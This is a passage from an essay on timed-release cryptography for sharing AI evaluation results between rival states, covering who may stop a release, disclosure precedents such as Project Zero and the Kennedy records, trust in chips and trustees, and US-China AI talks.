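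Refreshing shares guards against a thief who steals them gradually. The trustees jointly create random shares of zero and add them to their existing shares, which changes every share but not the key. In the earlier toy example, the key was 100 and the first three shares were 135, 180 and 235. Adding 12x + 3x² to the polynomial changes them to 150, 216 and 41 (modulo 257), and 3 × 150 − 3 × 216 + 41 still gives 100. A thief who stole the first two shares before the refresh and the third after it would compute 163 instead of the key. Benaloh and colleagues recommend regular refreshes for keys held in enclaves, ideally on machines from several manufacturers.

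But a refresh creates new chances of loss. A trustee who misses it is left with an obsolete share, and the procedure needs many machines to work together. Romailler's *Retro on the drand testnet outage of Feb 21, 2024* describes a resharing that went wrong on drand's test network. The previous resharing, nine months earlier, had involved twelve servers, with a threshold of seven. Two had failed to complete it, a third had since missed an upgrade, and a new employee had mistakenly overwritten the keys of a fourth. That left eight working servers. An upgrade then caused connection errors, the network fell behind for about 45 minutes, and the team abandoned the resharing.

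None of those four failures stopped the network, so such losses can build up unnoticed. The failures also suggest that 5% may be too optimistic, even allowing for people taking less care of a test network. If each trustee had a one-in-three chance of dropping out, a three-of-five scheme would lose the page 21% of the time. Someone should count the working shares regularly and replace missing ones well before the number approaches the threshold.

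Shorter delays reduce the risks of early disclosure and permanent loss because they leave less time for either to happen. If a trustee has a 5% chance of losing its share in any one month, and nobody replaces lost shares, it has a 46% chance of losing it within a year. A scheme that needs two of three shares then has a 44% chance of permanent loss, hardly better than a single trustee. Where the states have a choice, they should release results in stages rather than hold everything for the longest delay. The enclave could also use the same software and trustees to lock a dummy page until day two. If the dummy failed to open, the states would have four weeks to arrange another test before they needed the result.

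Limiting what the page contains is the only precaution that makes early disclosure less harmful without making permanent loss more likely. If a page with a total score and a few subtotals leaks on day ten, the states lose only the benefit of the delay.

Rehearsals are better at finding faults that cause loss than faults that cause leaks. Romailler points out that the test network exists so that problems appear there first, and a failed resharing on that network exposed several bugs that could have halted the main one. The rewrite that the team was testing also led to the flaw that endangered the group key, but that flaw interrupted nothing and no rehearsal revealed it. To find leaks, somebody has to try to read the page early. The NCSC recommends testing any timed-publication system beforehand and monitoring whether outsiders can reach the file during the event. The two states could hire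 a team to attack a dummy page for a month before trusting the system with a real one.

The two states should also agree in advance on what to do after each kind of accident. After a permanent loss, they could repeat the evaluation with the same model and test. Their original commitments would let each state confirm that the other had not substituted anything, and since nobody had read the first page, neither would know what result to avoid. This would work only if both kept their inputs unchanged until day 30. After an early disclosure to one state, the best remedy is to give the other the page immediately. That requires the first state to admit it has read the page, so the agreement should treat prompt admission much more leniently than concealment.

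## Who may stop a release

Suppose the two states sealed a full report, including the model's transcripts, instead of a page of scores. On day 10, an engineer in State B notices that one test question concerns a real flaw, which the manufacturer hasn't fixed, in network equipment that hospitals in both countries use. If the model answered the question correctly, the sealed report contains a working attack. Or the engineer might find errors in the answer key for a fifth of the questions, which would make the score meaningless. Either way, State B tells State A, but neither can read the report until it opens in 20 days.

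A faulty test is easier to deal with than results that contain dangerous information, because the states can run a corrected test and lock its result to the same date, so that the wrong score and the right one come out together. But nobody can take back a working attack once someone has read it, so dangerous information is the main reason to let someone stop a release.

### Who could hold the button

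If State A alone may cancel the release because of a danger, it regains its veto. It can claim a danger whenever it expects a bad result, and State B cannot check the claim while the report is sealed. In the earlier illustration, State A stood to lose 10 units from a damaging result, and it cut the power only if the chance of such a result was above 40%. Cancelling under the agreement looks more respectable than cutting the power. If State A loses only 1 unit by cancelling, it will cancel whenever that chance is above 10%. It also has until day 30 to decide, and can run more tests of its own in the meantime.

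If stopping a release requires both states' signatures, State A cannot suppress a bad score without State B's consent. Both states also had to agree to start the evaluation. State A might get State B's signature by offering a concession elsewhere, which is fair between the two states but not to any third party they had promised the result. A joint stop also fails if the danger is one-sided. State A can ask its own model the same question at any time, so it learns little from the report, but State B would gain a weapon, so it may refuse to sign or ask for something in return.

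A majority of trustees could break that deadlock, but the trustees can't read the report either, so they have to rely on what the states tell them. Instead of persuading State B, State A now needs to persuade three of the five trustees. The trustees may be fairer judges than the states, but they still have discretion, and both states have a month to lobby them. Adding more groups of trustees can make this worse. *Time-lock encryption* points out that if each group's key unlocks the next group's, every group gets a veto.

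If nobody can stop the release, there is nobody to lobby, but the attack becomes public on day 30. The states would have 20 days to get the manufacturer to fix the flaw, which they ought to do anyway.

### Which designs allow a stop

| Who can stop it | Design |
|---|---|
| Either state alone | The enclave splits the key and gives each state an essential half |
| Both states together | Each state's copy of the key sits in hardware that erases it on an order signed by both |
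| A majority of trustees | Five trustees hold shares of a key made for this report, and any three can rebuild it |
| Nobody | A puzzle or tlock, with no further layer of encryption |

Three of the trustees in the third row can stop the release by staying silent, whether or not the agreement mentions this.

No agreement can cancel a puzzle once copies have been distributed, because anyone with a copy and a computer can solve it without any further message. The states could sign a cancellation and delete their copies in front of cameras, but neither could prove that it hadn't kept another one. If State B stopped squaring and State A secretly carried on, State A would read the report alone. Each state therefore has a reason to keep squaring even after signing a cancellation. A plain tlock ciphertext is just as hard to cancel, since the network will still publish the signature for its other users.

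To stop a release jointly, the states need a key that they can verifiably destroy. The enclave protocol encrypts the report's key to each state's public key before it applies the timed lock, so both states could in principle cancel the release by deleting their private keys, but they cannot check each other's deletions. The small "reader" enclaves described earlier would work better, because each holds a private key that its owner is not supposed to be able to extract. The states could program both readers to erase their keys when they receive an order with two signatures.

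State A might still sign the order, let State B's reader erase its key, and withhold the order from its own reader. To prevent this, the states would post the order to the five public logs. A reader would release the report's key only after receiving statements from the operators of three logs, dated day 30 or later, that their logs do not contain the order. If no more than two logs are corrupt, State A cannot collect three false statements. But the operators of any three logs could keep the report closed by refusing to issue statements.

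### Release by default, with renewal

Often the states only need to postpone the release. If the manufacturer expects to fix the flaw in six weeks, the states could keep the report closed until then. Under a renewal rule, the report opens on day 30 unless both states have signed an extension to day 60. The readers and logs can enforce this the same way they would enforce a joint stop.

The delay continues only if both states renew it, so either state can end it by doing nothing. For example, a new government in State B that dislikes its predecessor's arrangement can let it lapse. If the report opened only when both states signed a release, each would have a veto.

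The agreement should limit the number of extensions. If it allows two of 30 days each, the report would open by day 90. The states should sign each extension several days early, because if a signature is late, the report would open even though both states wanted it closed. An extension is less secure than the original delay, because the timed lock opens on day 30 regardless, and after that only the readers' hardware keeps each state from reading its copy.

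A dead man's switch also releases information by default, but it does so when one person stops checking in. In 2010 WikiLeaks distributed a 1.4-gigabyte encrypted "insurance file". *Time-lock encryption* describes the usual assumption that supporters hold the key and would publish it if, for example, WikiLeaks' founder, Julian Assange, were assassinated. A keyholder who fell out with WikiLeaks could publish the key early, and a sole keyholder could lose it or refuse to release it.

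An automated switch might publish a file unless its owner checks in every week. This suits someone who wants to deter an attack on themselves, but it would be a poor choice for a joint evaluation. If State A were responsible for checking in, it could withhold the report forever, and if its staff accidentally missed a week, the report would be published early.

### Project Zero's 90 days

Google's Project Zero team looks for security flaws in widely used software, reports them to the vendors, and publishes the details after a fixed time. Project Zero (2019) explains that its researchers had previously let vendors set the timetable for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some vendors never fixed the flaw.

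Under Project Zero's rules until recently, a vendor had 90 days to release a fix. It could get a grace period of up to 14 days if it promised a fix within that time. If the vendor met the deadline, Project Zero generally waited another 30 days before publishing, so that users could install the fix.

By 29 July 2025, Project Zero had set this deadline for 2,131 flaws. It had published 95 of them without a fix being available, and it counts the other 95.5% as fixed in time. The figures look different on either side of February 2015, when the grace period began:

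| | Before the grace period | Since the grace period began |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 204 | 1,927 |
| Fixed within 90 days | 169 (83%) | 1,629 (84.5%) |
| Fixed in the extra 14 days | – | 238 (12.4%) |
| Published without a fix | 35 (17%) | 60 (3.1%) |

The share fixed within 90 days barely changed, so nearly all of the improvement came from the two-week grace period. Some of those fixes would have been only days late without it. Project Zero had introduced the grace period after cases such as a vendor whose monthly update was due two days after the deadline. But some vendors may also have started treating day 104 as the real deadline.

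Google has granted longer extensions in only 10 of 2,103 cases (about 0.5%), on five occasions, and Project Zero lists them all. The longest delay was 216 days, for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

Project Zero has gradually removed discretion from its disclosure policy. Its researchers used to choose when to make a report public after the deadline. Willis (2020) announced that reports would become public automatically on day 90, or earlier if Project Zero and the vendor agreed. On 13 November 2026, Project Zero abolished the grace period and the 30-day wait (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). It now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. This limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

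AI is the main reason for the change. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and Silvanovich writes that negotiating with vendors over each one is becoming "unmanageable". AI also makes it more likely that an attacker will find the same flaw during the delay. She still allows for rare exceptions like Spectre and Meltdown.

The shorter deadlines will be hard to meet. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of its recent reports, showed 57 closed reports from 2026 by 3 November. Vendors had closed 54 of them within 90 days, but only 36 within 60 days and 19 within 30. Another six were still open past the deadline, five of them concerning Google's own Pixel and Android products.

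### The Kennedy records

The U.S. Congress's *President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection Act of 1992* also set a fixed date, requiring the government to release every record in full within 25 years, by 26 October 2017. The president could postpone a release by certifying that it would cause an identifiable harm, for example to intelligence operations or foreign relations, that outweighed the public interest.

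The National Archives published 2,800 documents on the day of the deadline, but President Trump withheld about 30,000 others, as UPI's *Trump releases some, not all, JFK assassination documents* reported. He gave the agencies six months to review them. The Archives released four more batches that autumn and another 19,045 documents on 26 April 2018, according to the National Archives' *New Group of JFK Assassination Documents Available to the Public* (2018). By then it was withholding no document in full, but many still had passages blacked out, and Trump postponed their full release until October 2021.

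About 14,000 records still contained classified information when that date arrived, according to the National Archives' *President Biden Issues Memorandum on the Public Release of Withheld JFK Assassination Records* (2021). President Biden postponed most of them until 15 December 2022. The law called for weighing a specific harm against the public interest, but the White House's *Memorandum for the Heads of Executive Departments and Agencies* (2021) certified everything the agencies had asked to withhold, pending a year of review. In December 2022, Biden temporarily postponed release again. *Memorandum on Certification Regarding Disclosure of Information in Certain Records* (Biden, 2023) postponed the remainder without setting a date. Instead, the agencies' plans listed events that would trigger each release.

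That made five postponements in less than six years. On 18 March 2025, after Trump returned to office and ordered the records declassified, the government released over 80,000 pages (National Archives, 2025). The National Archives' *Current Status of the JFK Records Collection* describes these as the last of the records withheld for classification. But on 30 November 2026 a congressional task force concluded that the government had still not fully met the law's requirements (House Oversight Committee, *Task Force on the Declassification of Federal Secrets Releases Report on Status*). The CIA told Newsweek that it had fully complied (Mollman, *New JFK Assassination Report Released*).

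Both deadlines could be waived, and the important difference is who could waive them. A software vendor that wants more time has to ask Project Zero, which usually says no. The agencies that wanted the Kennedy records closed had to ask the head of their own government. In the running example, the Kennedy arrangement would let State A's president decide whether State A's result was too dangerous to release.

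The comparison is limited because Project Zero handles hundreds of flaws, and each exception encourages the next vendor to ask for one, whereas the Kennedy records were a single collection that could identify living informants. Despite the postponements, the 1992 law opened congressional records that would otherwise have stayed closed until at least 2029, and agencies had to review what they were withholding as each date approached.

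The law originally gave an independent board of five private citizens a role in judging postponements. The board closed in 1998, so no comparable body existed to examine the agencies' requests when the deadline came in 2017. If the two states want trustees to rule on whether to stop a release, they should make sure the trustees will still be in office on the release date.

A deadline that nobody can waive would have prevented all five postponements, but it would also have published the informants' names. It would have forced Google to disclose Spectre and Meltdown after 90 days, although Google judged that vendors needed 216. Such a deadline suits only information that the parties would be willing to release even if things went badly.

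### Disclosing less

The simplest way to need fewer exceptions is to seal less information. Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced each flaw within about a week of reporting it, giving only the vendor, the product and the dates. Willis (2025) calls this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Similarly, a pass-or-fail result could show State B that the model can break into hospital networks without revealing how.

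Disclosing the report only to the other party helps less, because it keeps the attack from criminals but not from State B, the reader State A worries about most. Even a short delay before State B publishes or uses the details could matter. Project Zero used to argue that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helped attackers because turning a report into a reliable attack took a lot of work, but AI has made that work much faster.

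The two states could therefore let the score open on day 30 with no way to stop it, and keep the transcripts under the split key described earlier, which lets either state block their release. A veto by one state does much less damage here, because State A can use it to hide how its model broke into the networks but not how often it succeeded. State B would be somewhat less able to check a score it disputed, though the states could let a neutral inspector read the transcripts in that case.

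## Whether states would accept losing a veto

Even if only the score opens automatically, each state has to give up control over a fact about its own most powerful models. No state appears to have proposed such a rule. The argument that two rivals should accept one anyway has four premises:

1. Each state gains more from seeing the other's damaging results than it loses by showing its own.
2. As long as both states keep a veto, neither can fully believe the other's favourable results.
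3. Either state can still refuse an evaluation before it starts.
4. Both states can trust the chips, trustees and mathematics that carry out the release.

In the running example, only State A submits a model, which State B tests. A real agreement would probably have to work in both directions, so suppose each state submits a model for the other to test and both pages open on day 30.

### What each state gains and loses

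In the earlier illustration, State A lost 10 units from a damaging result and 4 from a suspicious power failure. If State A can veto a page after reading it, the veto saves 6 units whenever its own result is damaging. But State B has a veto too, and will use it on the results that State A most wants to see. If a damaging result about State B's model is worth 8 units more to State A than an unexplained failure, and each state has a 30% chance of a damaging result, State A gains an average of 1.8 units from its own veto and loses an average of 2.4 from State B's. State A therefore does better if both give up their vetoes.

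But if the chance that its own result is damaging exceeds 40%, State A would rather both states kept their vetoes. So the states with the most to hide are the most likely to refuse to give them up. A state that leads in AI may also think it would lose more from disclosure than it would learn. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that American labs had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that thinks this way has little reason to give its rival a precise measurement of its lead.

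The states would be more likely to accept losing a veto if they signed early. If they agree now on rules for every model they test over the next three years, neither can be sure whose results will be worse, so each has to consider both what it would learn from the other's results and what its own would reveal. A state that is ahead and expects to stay there will find this less persuasive, and may want something else in return, such as a trade concession.

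Whether a state would give up its veto also depends a lot on what happens after a bad score. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that requires tests of how much a model would help someone build weapons of mass destruction. If the risk looks unmanageable, the developer has to reduce it before deploying the model on a large scale. Under such a rule, a damaging page would delay State A by months as well as embarrass it, so State A would have more reason to keep its veto. States should therefore find it easier to sign an agreement that only requires them to share scores.

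### Why a veto casts doubt on good results

A favourable page signed by the enclave is genuine whether or not State A could have suppressed it, so it may seem odd that a veto could discredit a result that nobody vetoed.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out an argument that suggests the veto hardly matters. Suppose everybody knows that State A has a result that others could check. If State A says nothing, State B will assume the result is worse than average. State A will then want to publish anything better than average, which makes silence look even worse, and so on until only the very worst result is worth hiding. State B can therefore infer the worst result from silence, so it doesn't need an automatic release.

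A state can fairly treat another's silence as a confession only if the silence has no innocent explanation. Suppose 20 out of 100 tests fail because of genuine faults. Of the other 80, 56 produce favourable results and 24 produce damaging ones, which State A suppresses and blames on faults. State B sees 44 failures. It knows that some are fake, but 20 are real, so it cannot fairly treat any one of them as a confession.

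A state with a veto could retest a dangerous model until it looked harmless by luck. Suppose such a model has a one-in-ten chance of looking harmless on any one test. If State A can veto each result and ask for another test, it has a 65% chance of at least one good result in ten attempts. State B would know about the other attempts, since it has to send its test each time, but not their results. If neither state had a veto, State B would see the bad results as well as the good one.

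A state with a safe model has its own reason to give up its veto over disclosure, because its good results will then be more convincing. But a state that would rather keep its rival guessing about its strength gains little from that credibility.

### Refusing to take part

A state can more easily accept losing its veto if the loss applies only to tests it has chosen to take. State A can decline to submit its newest model, and it can leave the agreement between tests. If its government changes, the new leaders are bound only by pages already sealed, and for no more than 30 days.

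However, a state that can refuse without penalty will submit only the models it expects to do well. It would suppress bad results before the test instead of after it. State B is still better off, because State A has to guess how a secret test will go and can't pass off a refusal as an accident, such as a power cut.

State B could also attach consequences to refusal. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a real violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty could make the refusal itself a breach. But the more serious the consequences, the less the option to refuse reassures a state that is nervous about joining. The states might compromise by allowing each to refuse one test a year without giving a reason and treating any further refusal as a breach.

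### Vetoes that states have given up

States have agreed several times to let something happen unless enough of them act to stop it. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO), members adopted a ruling in a trade dispute only by consensus, so the losing country could block it. Since the WTO began in 1995, its members have adopted rulings automatically unless every member, including the winner, objects. In exchange for losing the veto, countries got the right to appeal. The two states could copy this by offering a retest to either one that disputes a score, as long as the first score is still published.

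The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran came closer to a timed release. A UN Security Council resolution lifted sanctions but included a "snapback". Any country in the deal could report that Iran was seriously in breach, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution. Russia and China, which could normally veto new sanctions, therefore gave up the power to stop the old ones from returning. Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the option expired. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won four of the Council's fifteen votes, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

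Two other arrangements concern reports about a state's own conduct. The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee visits prisons and police stations, and its reports stay confidential unless the government agrees to publish them. Some governments, including those of Finland, Sweden and Ukraine, have agreed in advance to publish all future reports. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reviews how well each party to its 1997 anti-bribery convention enforces it. The country under review can comment on the report but cannot veto its adoption or publication. After Britain dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia, the reviewers severely criticised Britain in a report published in 2008, and Britain passed a new bribery law two years later.

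These precedents suggest that a state will sometimes give up a veto before it knows whom the result will hurt. But the stakes were usually lower than in a test of a powerful AI model. Trade rulings and prison reports rarely reveal military secrets, and the sanctions that Russia and China could no longer block were on Iran, not on themselves.

The Open Skies Treaty is a better match on that point. From 2002, its members could fly unarmed planes over each other's territory and photograph military sites. A country could restrict a flight over its territory for safety reasons but not to protect a secret, and every member could get copies of the pictures. The treaty limited the cameras to a resolution of about 30 centimetres, enough to recognise a tank but not to study its parts. A page with a total score and a few subtotals limits detail in a similar way. Even with that compromise, the United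 States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021, less than twenty years after it took effect.

### How states have recovered a veto

Some states have found another way to block rulings they can't veto. The WTO's members can't easily block a ruling, but they appoint the judges of its appeals body by consensus. From 2017 the United States blocked every appointment, complaining that the judges had exceeded their powers. In December 2019 the body fell below the three judges it needs to hear a case. A country that loses can now delay the ruling indefinitely by appealing to a body with no judges. In 2020 the European Union, China and others set up a substitute, but it covers only the members that join.

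Russia and China said the 2025 snapback of UN sanctions on Iran was invalid and refused to recognise the restored sanctions. In 2020, most of the Security Council rejected an American attempt to use the snapback because the United States had left the nuclear deal two years earlier. Both disputes were about whether someone had properly triggered the snapback. Timed-release encryption would give states less to argue about, because it opens on a set date without anyone having to trigger it.

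Russia has also withheld data. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a missile test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five employees of Russia's nuclear agency. Within days, several Russian stations that monitor airborne radioactive particles stopped sending data to the international body preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban treaty. Their operators reported communication and network problems. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary, which was correct because the treaty has never entered into force. Some stations came back online later that month and began sending the missing data. The network's seismic and sound sensors had already detected the explosion.

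Some of these methods would not work against a timed release. Russia can refuse to enforce sanctions, and a losing country can ignore a trade ruling, because sanctions and rulings depend on what governments do afterwards. A released page needs no enforcement, so once State B has read it, State A can dispute the score but can't take back the information.

The methods that act earlier are much more dangerous. An enclave could lose power during a test, much as Russian monitoring stations stopped sending data after an accident in 2019, and Russia faced no obvious penalty for that. The American blockade of appointments suggests a subtler risk. If both states have to approve each new trustee, either can leave seats vacant until too few trustees remain to release a key. When they sign the agreement, the states should name substitutes who take over without a further vote.

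States can also leave such arrangements. Russia let the anti-torture committee publish only a few of its many reports, and in September 2025 it passed a law to withdraw from the underlying convention. State A could likewise leave a joint evaluation, but leaving would not affect a page already sealed and on the public logs.

### An escrow that leaves the owner in control

In 2019 the arms control researchers Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a sealed declaration that lets the owner keep its veto. Their paper, *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, uses North Korea as its example. A state that agrees to give up nuclear weapons would normally have to start by declaring all its sites, but it may fear that its enemies will use the list for targeting if the talks collapse.

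In the proposed escrow, the state makes a complete declaration on the first day but hands it over as cryptographic commitments. It then opens the entries in stages as the negotiations advance, and inspectors visit the sites listed in the opened entries. Since the state cannot change a sealed entry, it cannot adapt the list to what the inspectors have found. If another country's spies discover a factory the state has not yet revealed, the state has to open an entry for it or admit that the declaration was incomplete.

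The list's owner decides when to open each entry and can stop opening them. This control is the main attraction for North Korea, because a list that opened on a fixed date would reach its enemies even if they had broken their promises. The other side can accept this because the concessions it offers in return also stall if disclosure stalls.

The escrow's approach is less suited to an evaluation result. The first entry in a nuclear declaration is useful without the rest, but a page with a few scores has little to open in stages. State A also knows what its declaration contains when it signs, whereas neither state knows a test's result before running it. The approach makes more sense for the transcripts, which would be dangerous to disclose early. State A could open individual answers as State B fixed the flaws they exposed.

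### Whose chips

The fourth premise, that both states can trust the machinery, is the weakest at present. The certificates that show an enclave is genuine come mainly from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, which are all American companies. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, calls the origin of the chips' keys the hardest part to accept. Anyone who has a chip's secret key, or can certify a new one, could forge a statement about what an enclave is running without owning the chip. If the United States hosted a test of its own model, China would have to accept an American company's signature as evidence that an American data centre had run the test properly.

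Gloria Z concludes that relying only on manufacturers based in one country is probably unacceptable. An auditor could inspect a manufacturer's factory, but then everyone else would have to trust the auditor. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra would let both states examine the part that guards the keys. They would still need to check that the factory had followed the design.

China has already voiced suspicion of American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in a chip it sold there, and Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few of the most advanced Nvidia chips that Washington would let them buy, because China was building its own. If China succeeds, the two states could run each test on one American and one Chinese machine and compare the signed results, but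 this would expose their secrets to both machines.

Secrecy is a harder problem than delivery. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers today's enclaves good enough for work of low to medium sensitivity, such as testing commercial models, but would not rely on them to withstand a serious attempt by the United States or China to break in. He suggests combining commitments with a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. State A's ordinary machines would produce commitments to a model and its outputs while running it. The neutral centre would later check that the data State A supplied matched those commitments, then run State B's tests on it. This would also make it harder for State A to submit a weaker model than the one it uses.

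Stolen weights would harm State A more than a leaked page, because State B would have the model itself, while a leak would only embarrass State A a few weeks early. A state that doesn't trust the enclave will refuse to load its model, so the question of a veto won't arise.

### Whose trustees

Each state will be suspicious of trustees that the other can pressure. The drand network includes American companies such as Cloudflare, which are subject to American court orders, so China might reasonably ask for a separate network.

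Suppose the states appoint nine trustees, of which each state picks three and they choose three together from neutral countries. The threshold determines how many of the neutral trustees State A has to win over, assuming that its own three do as it says and State B's three never help it:

| Shares needed | To open the page early | To keep it closed on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Four of nine | One neutral trustee | All three |
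| Five of nine | Two | Two |
| Six of nine | All three | One |

State B would be in the same position. A threshold of five seems the fairest, but if the states mainly want to prevent withholding, they should choose four and accept a greater risk of early disclosure. Each state must believe that the neutral trustees would resist pressure from a great power, even if it doubts the honesty of the other state's trustees. The states may find it difficult to agree on three such neutral countries.

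### Whose constants

Cryptographic programs contain fixed numbers that someone chose, and rivals may worry about the choice even when they can read every line of the code. In 2000 the United States adopted a standard set of elliptic curves, the structures behind many digital signatures. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied a number called a seed for each curve, and the curve's coefficients were computed by hashing that seed. This was supposed to show that nobody had designed the curves by hand, but the agency did not explain where the seeds came from. If one curve in a million had a weakness that only the NSA knew about, the agency could have found a weak curve by trying about a million seeds.

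People had some reason to worry. In 2007 two cryptographers showed that whoever chose the constants in another NSA-designed algorithm, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, could have kept a secret that let them predict its output. The US standards agency stopped recommending the algorithm in 2014.

The origin of the seeds was unexplained until October 2026. People looking for it had been following an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a Claude model had traced them to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock, which makes a back door much less plausible. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer, described reproducing the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

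The agency could have avoided 26 years of suspicion by publishing a short record of how it made the numbers. The two states should insist on the same kind of record for every constant in their release system, including the curve and the hash function. Drand's curve dates from 2017, when the developers of the cryptocurrency Zcash published the rule they used to choose it. A published rule leaves much less room for a hidden choice, though a suspicious state might still ask who wrote the rule.

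If a constant can be random, the states can generate it together. Each picks a random number and sends the other a commitment to it. Once both commitments have arrived, the states open them and hash the two numbers together to get the constant. Because each state commits before seeing the other's number, neither can choose its number to produce a particular constant. State A could still see State B's number first, dislike the resulting constant and refuse to open its own commitment. That would only give it another random draw, and it would need about a million suspicious refusals to find a one-in-a-million weakness. Timed commitments would prevent this too, since State B could force State A's commitment open.

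The states could also combine encryption schemes from both sides, so that neither had to rely on the other's mathematics for secrecy. China has a national standard for identity-based encryption, SM9, which uses names as public keys the way tlock uses round numbers. The enclave could encrypt the page in two layers, one with SM9 and one with a drand-style scheme, and add a long puzzle as a backup.

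### How ready the technology is

Researchers who study verification of AI agreements broadly agree that confidential tests are possible in principle but not ready for rival states. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) list three main difficulties when countries evaluate each other's models: testing the right model, protecting both sides' secrets and making the test informative. They do not list failure to deliver the result. They expected basic versions of the technology soon but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

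Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, estimate which kinds of agreement states could verify now and which they could verify after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | Now | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
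| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

An agreement to exchange a few scores resembles the first row. An agreement that used the scores to decide which models a state may run would belong with the regulation of data centres, and would have to wait. Harack and colleagues say the central political challenge for some of these agreements is a conflict between transparency and security, because the openness that proves compliance may also make a state less secure.

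The hardware is likely to take the longest. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring chips, checking claims about them and enforcing rules. Those most needed for treaties, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Meanwhile, more countries may start producing advanced chips, which would make it harder to get the mechanisms into all the chips.

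Ansari argues that treaty hardware should reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, but need not make it impossible. This is a sensible standard for delivering results. If the hardware shows that State A interfered with a test, State A can no longer blame a fault, and State B can demand another run. The standard is less satisfactory for secrecy, because detecting tampering does not recover stolen weights.

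People can fill some of the gaps before the technology is ready. Scher and Thiergart expect that physical inspections could often substitute for missing technology, and Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as relatively simple measures with good precedents. Interviews could help establish whether a power failure was genuine. But a whistleblower who revealed a sealed result early would defeat the delay, so states would have to limit what staff may report and to whom.

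### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China, the two governments most likely to need such an arrangement, have only begun to talk about AI risks. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) shows that they described the dialogue in very similar terms, except that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that their summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

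On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This seems to be the closest either government has come to joint evaluation. But sharing methods does not oblige a state to share its results. The incident channel also lets each government decide what to report, so both keep a full veto.

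When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The same day, Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", though he acknowledged that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two men had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention this agreement.

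Trump's position may leave more room for shared test results than for limits on development. Exchanging scores would not stop any company from building a model, and Bessent has said that the safeguards he described have nothing to do with competition. But the companies would have to put their models into machines that a rival government had helped to approve, which would be a big step while Washington is cutting off access to chips. In the week of the summit, the Commerce Department moved to restrict the computing power that Chinese companies can rent in data centres abroad.

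The next meeting between Trump and Xi is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. As a modest step in their dialogue, the two countries could jointly test an old public model on harmless questions and lock the score for a week with trustees from both sides. Neither side would reveal anything important, so neither would need a veto. They would find out whether they can agree on a chip, a list of trustees and an explanation if the score fails to unlock.

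A crisis could make both governments more ambitious. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that led to deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. If an AI disaster had a similar effect, the governments would have to use whatever tested verification technology already existed.
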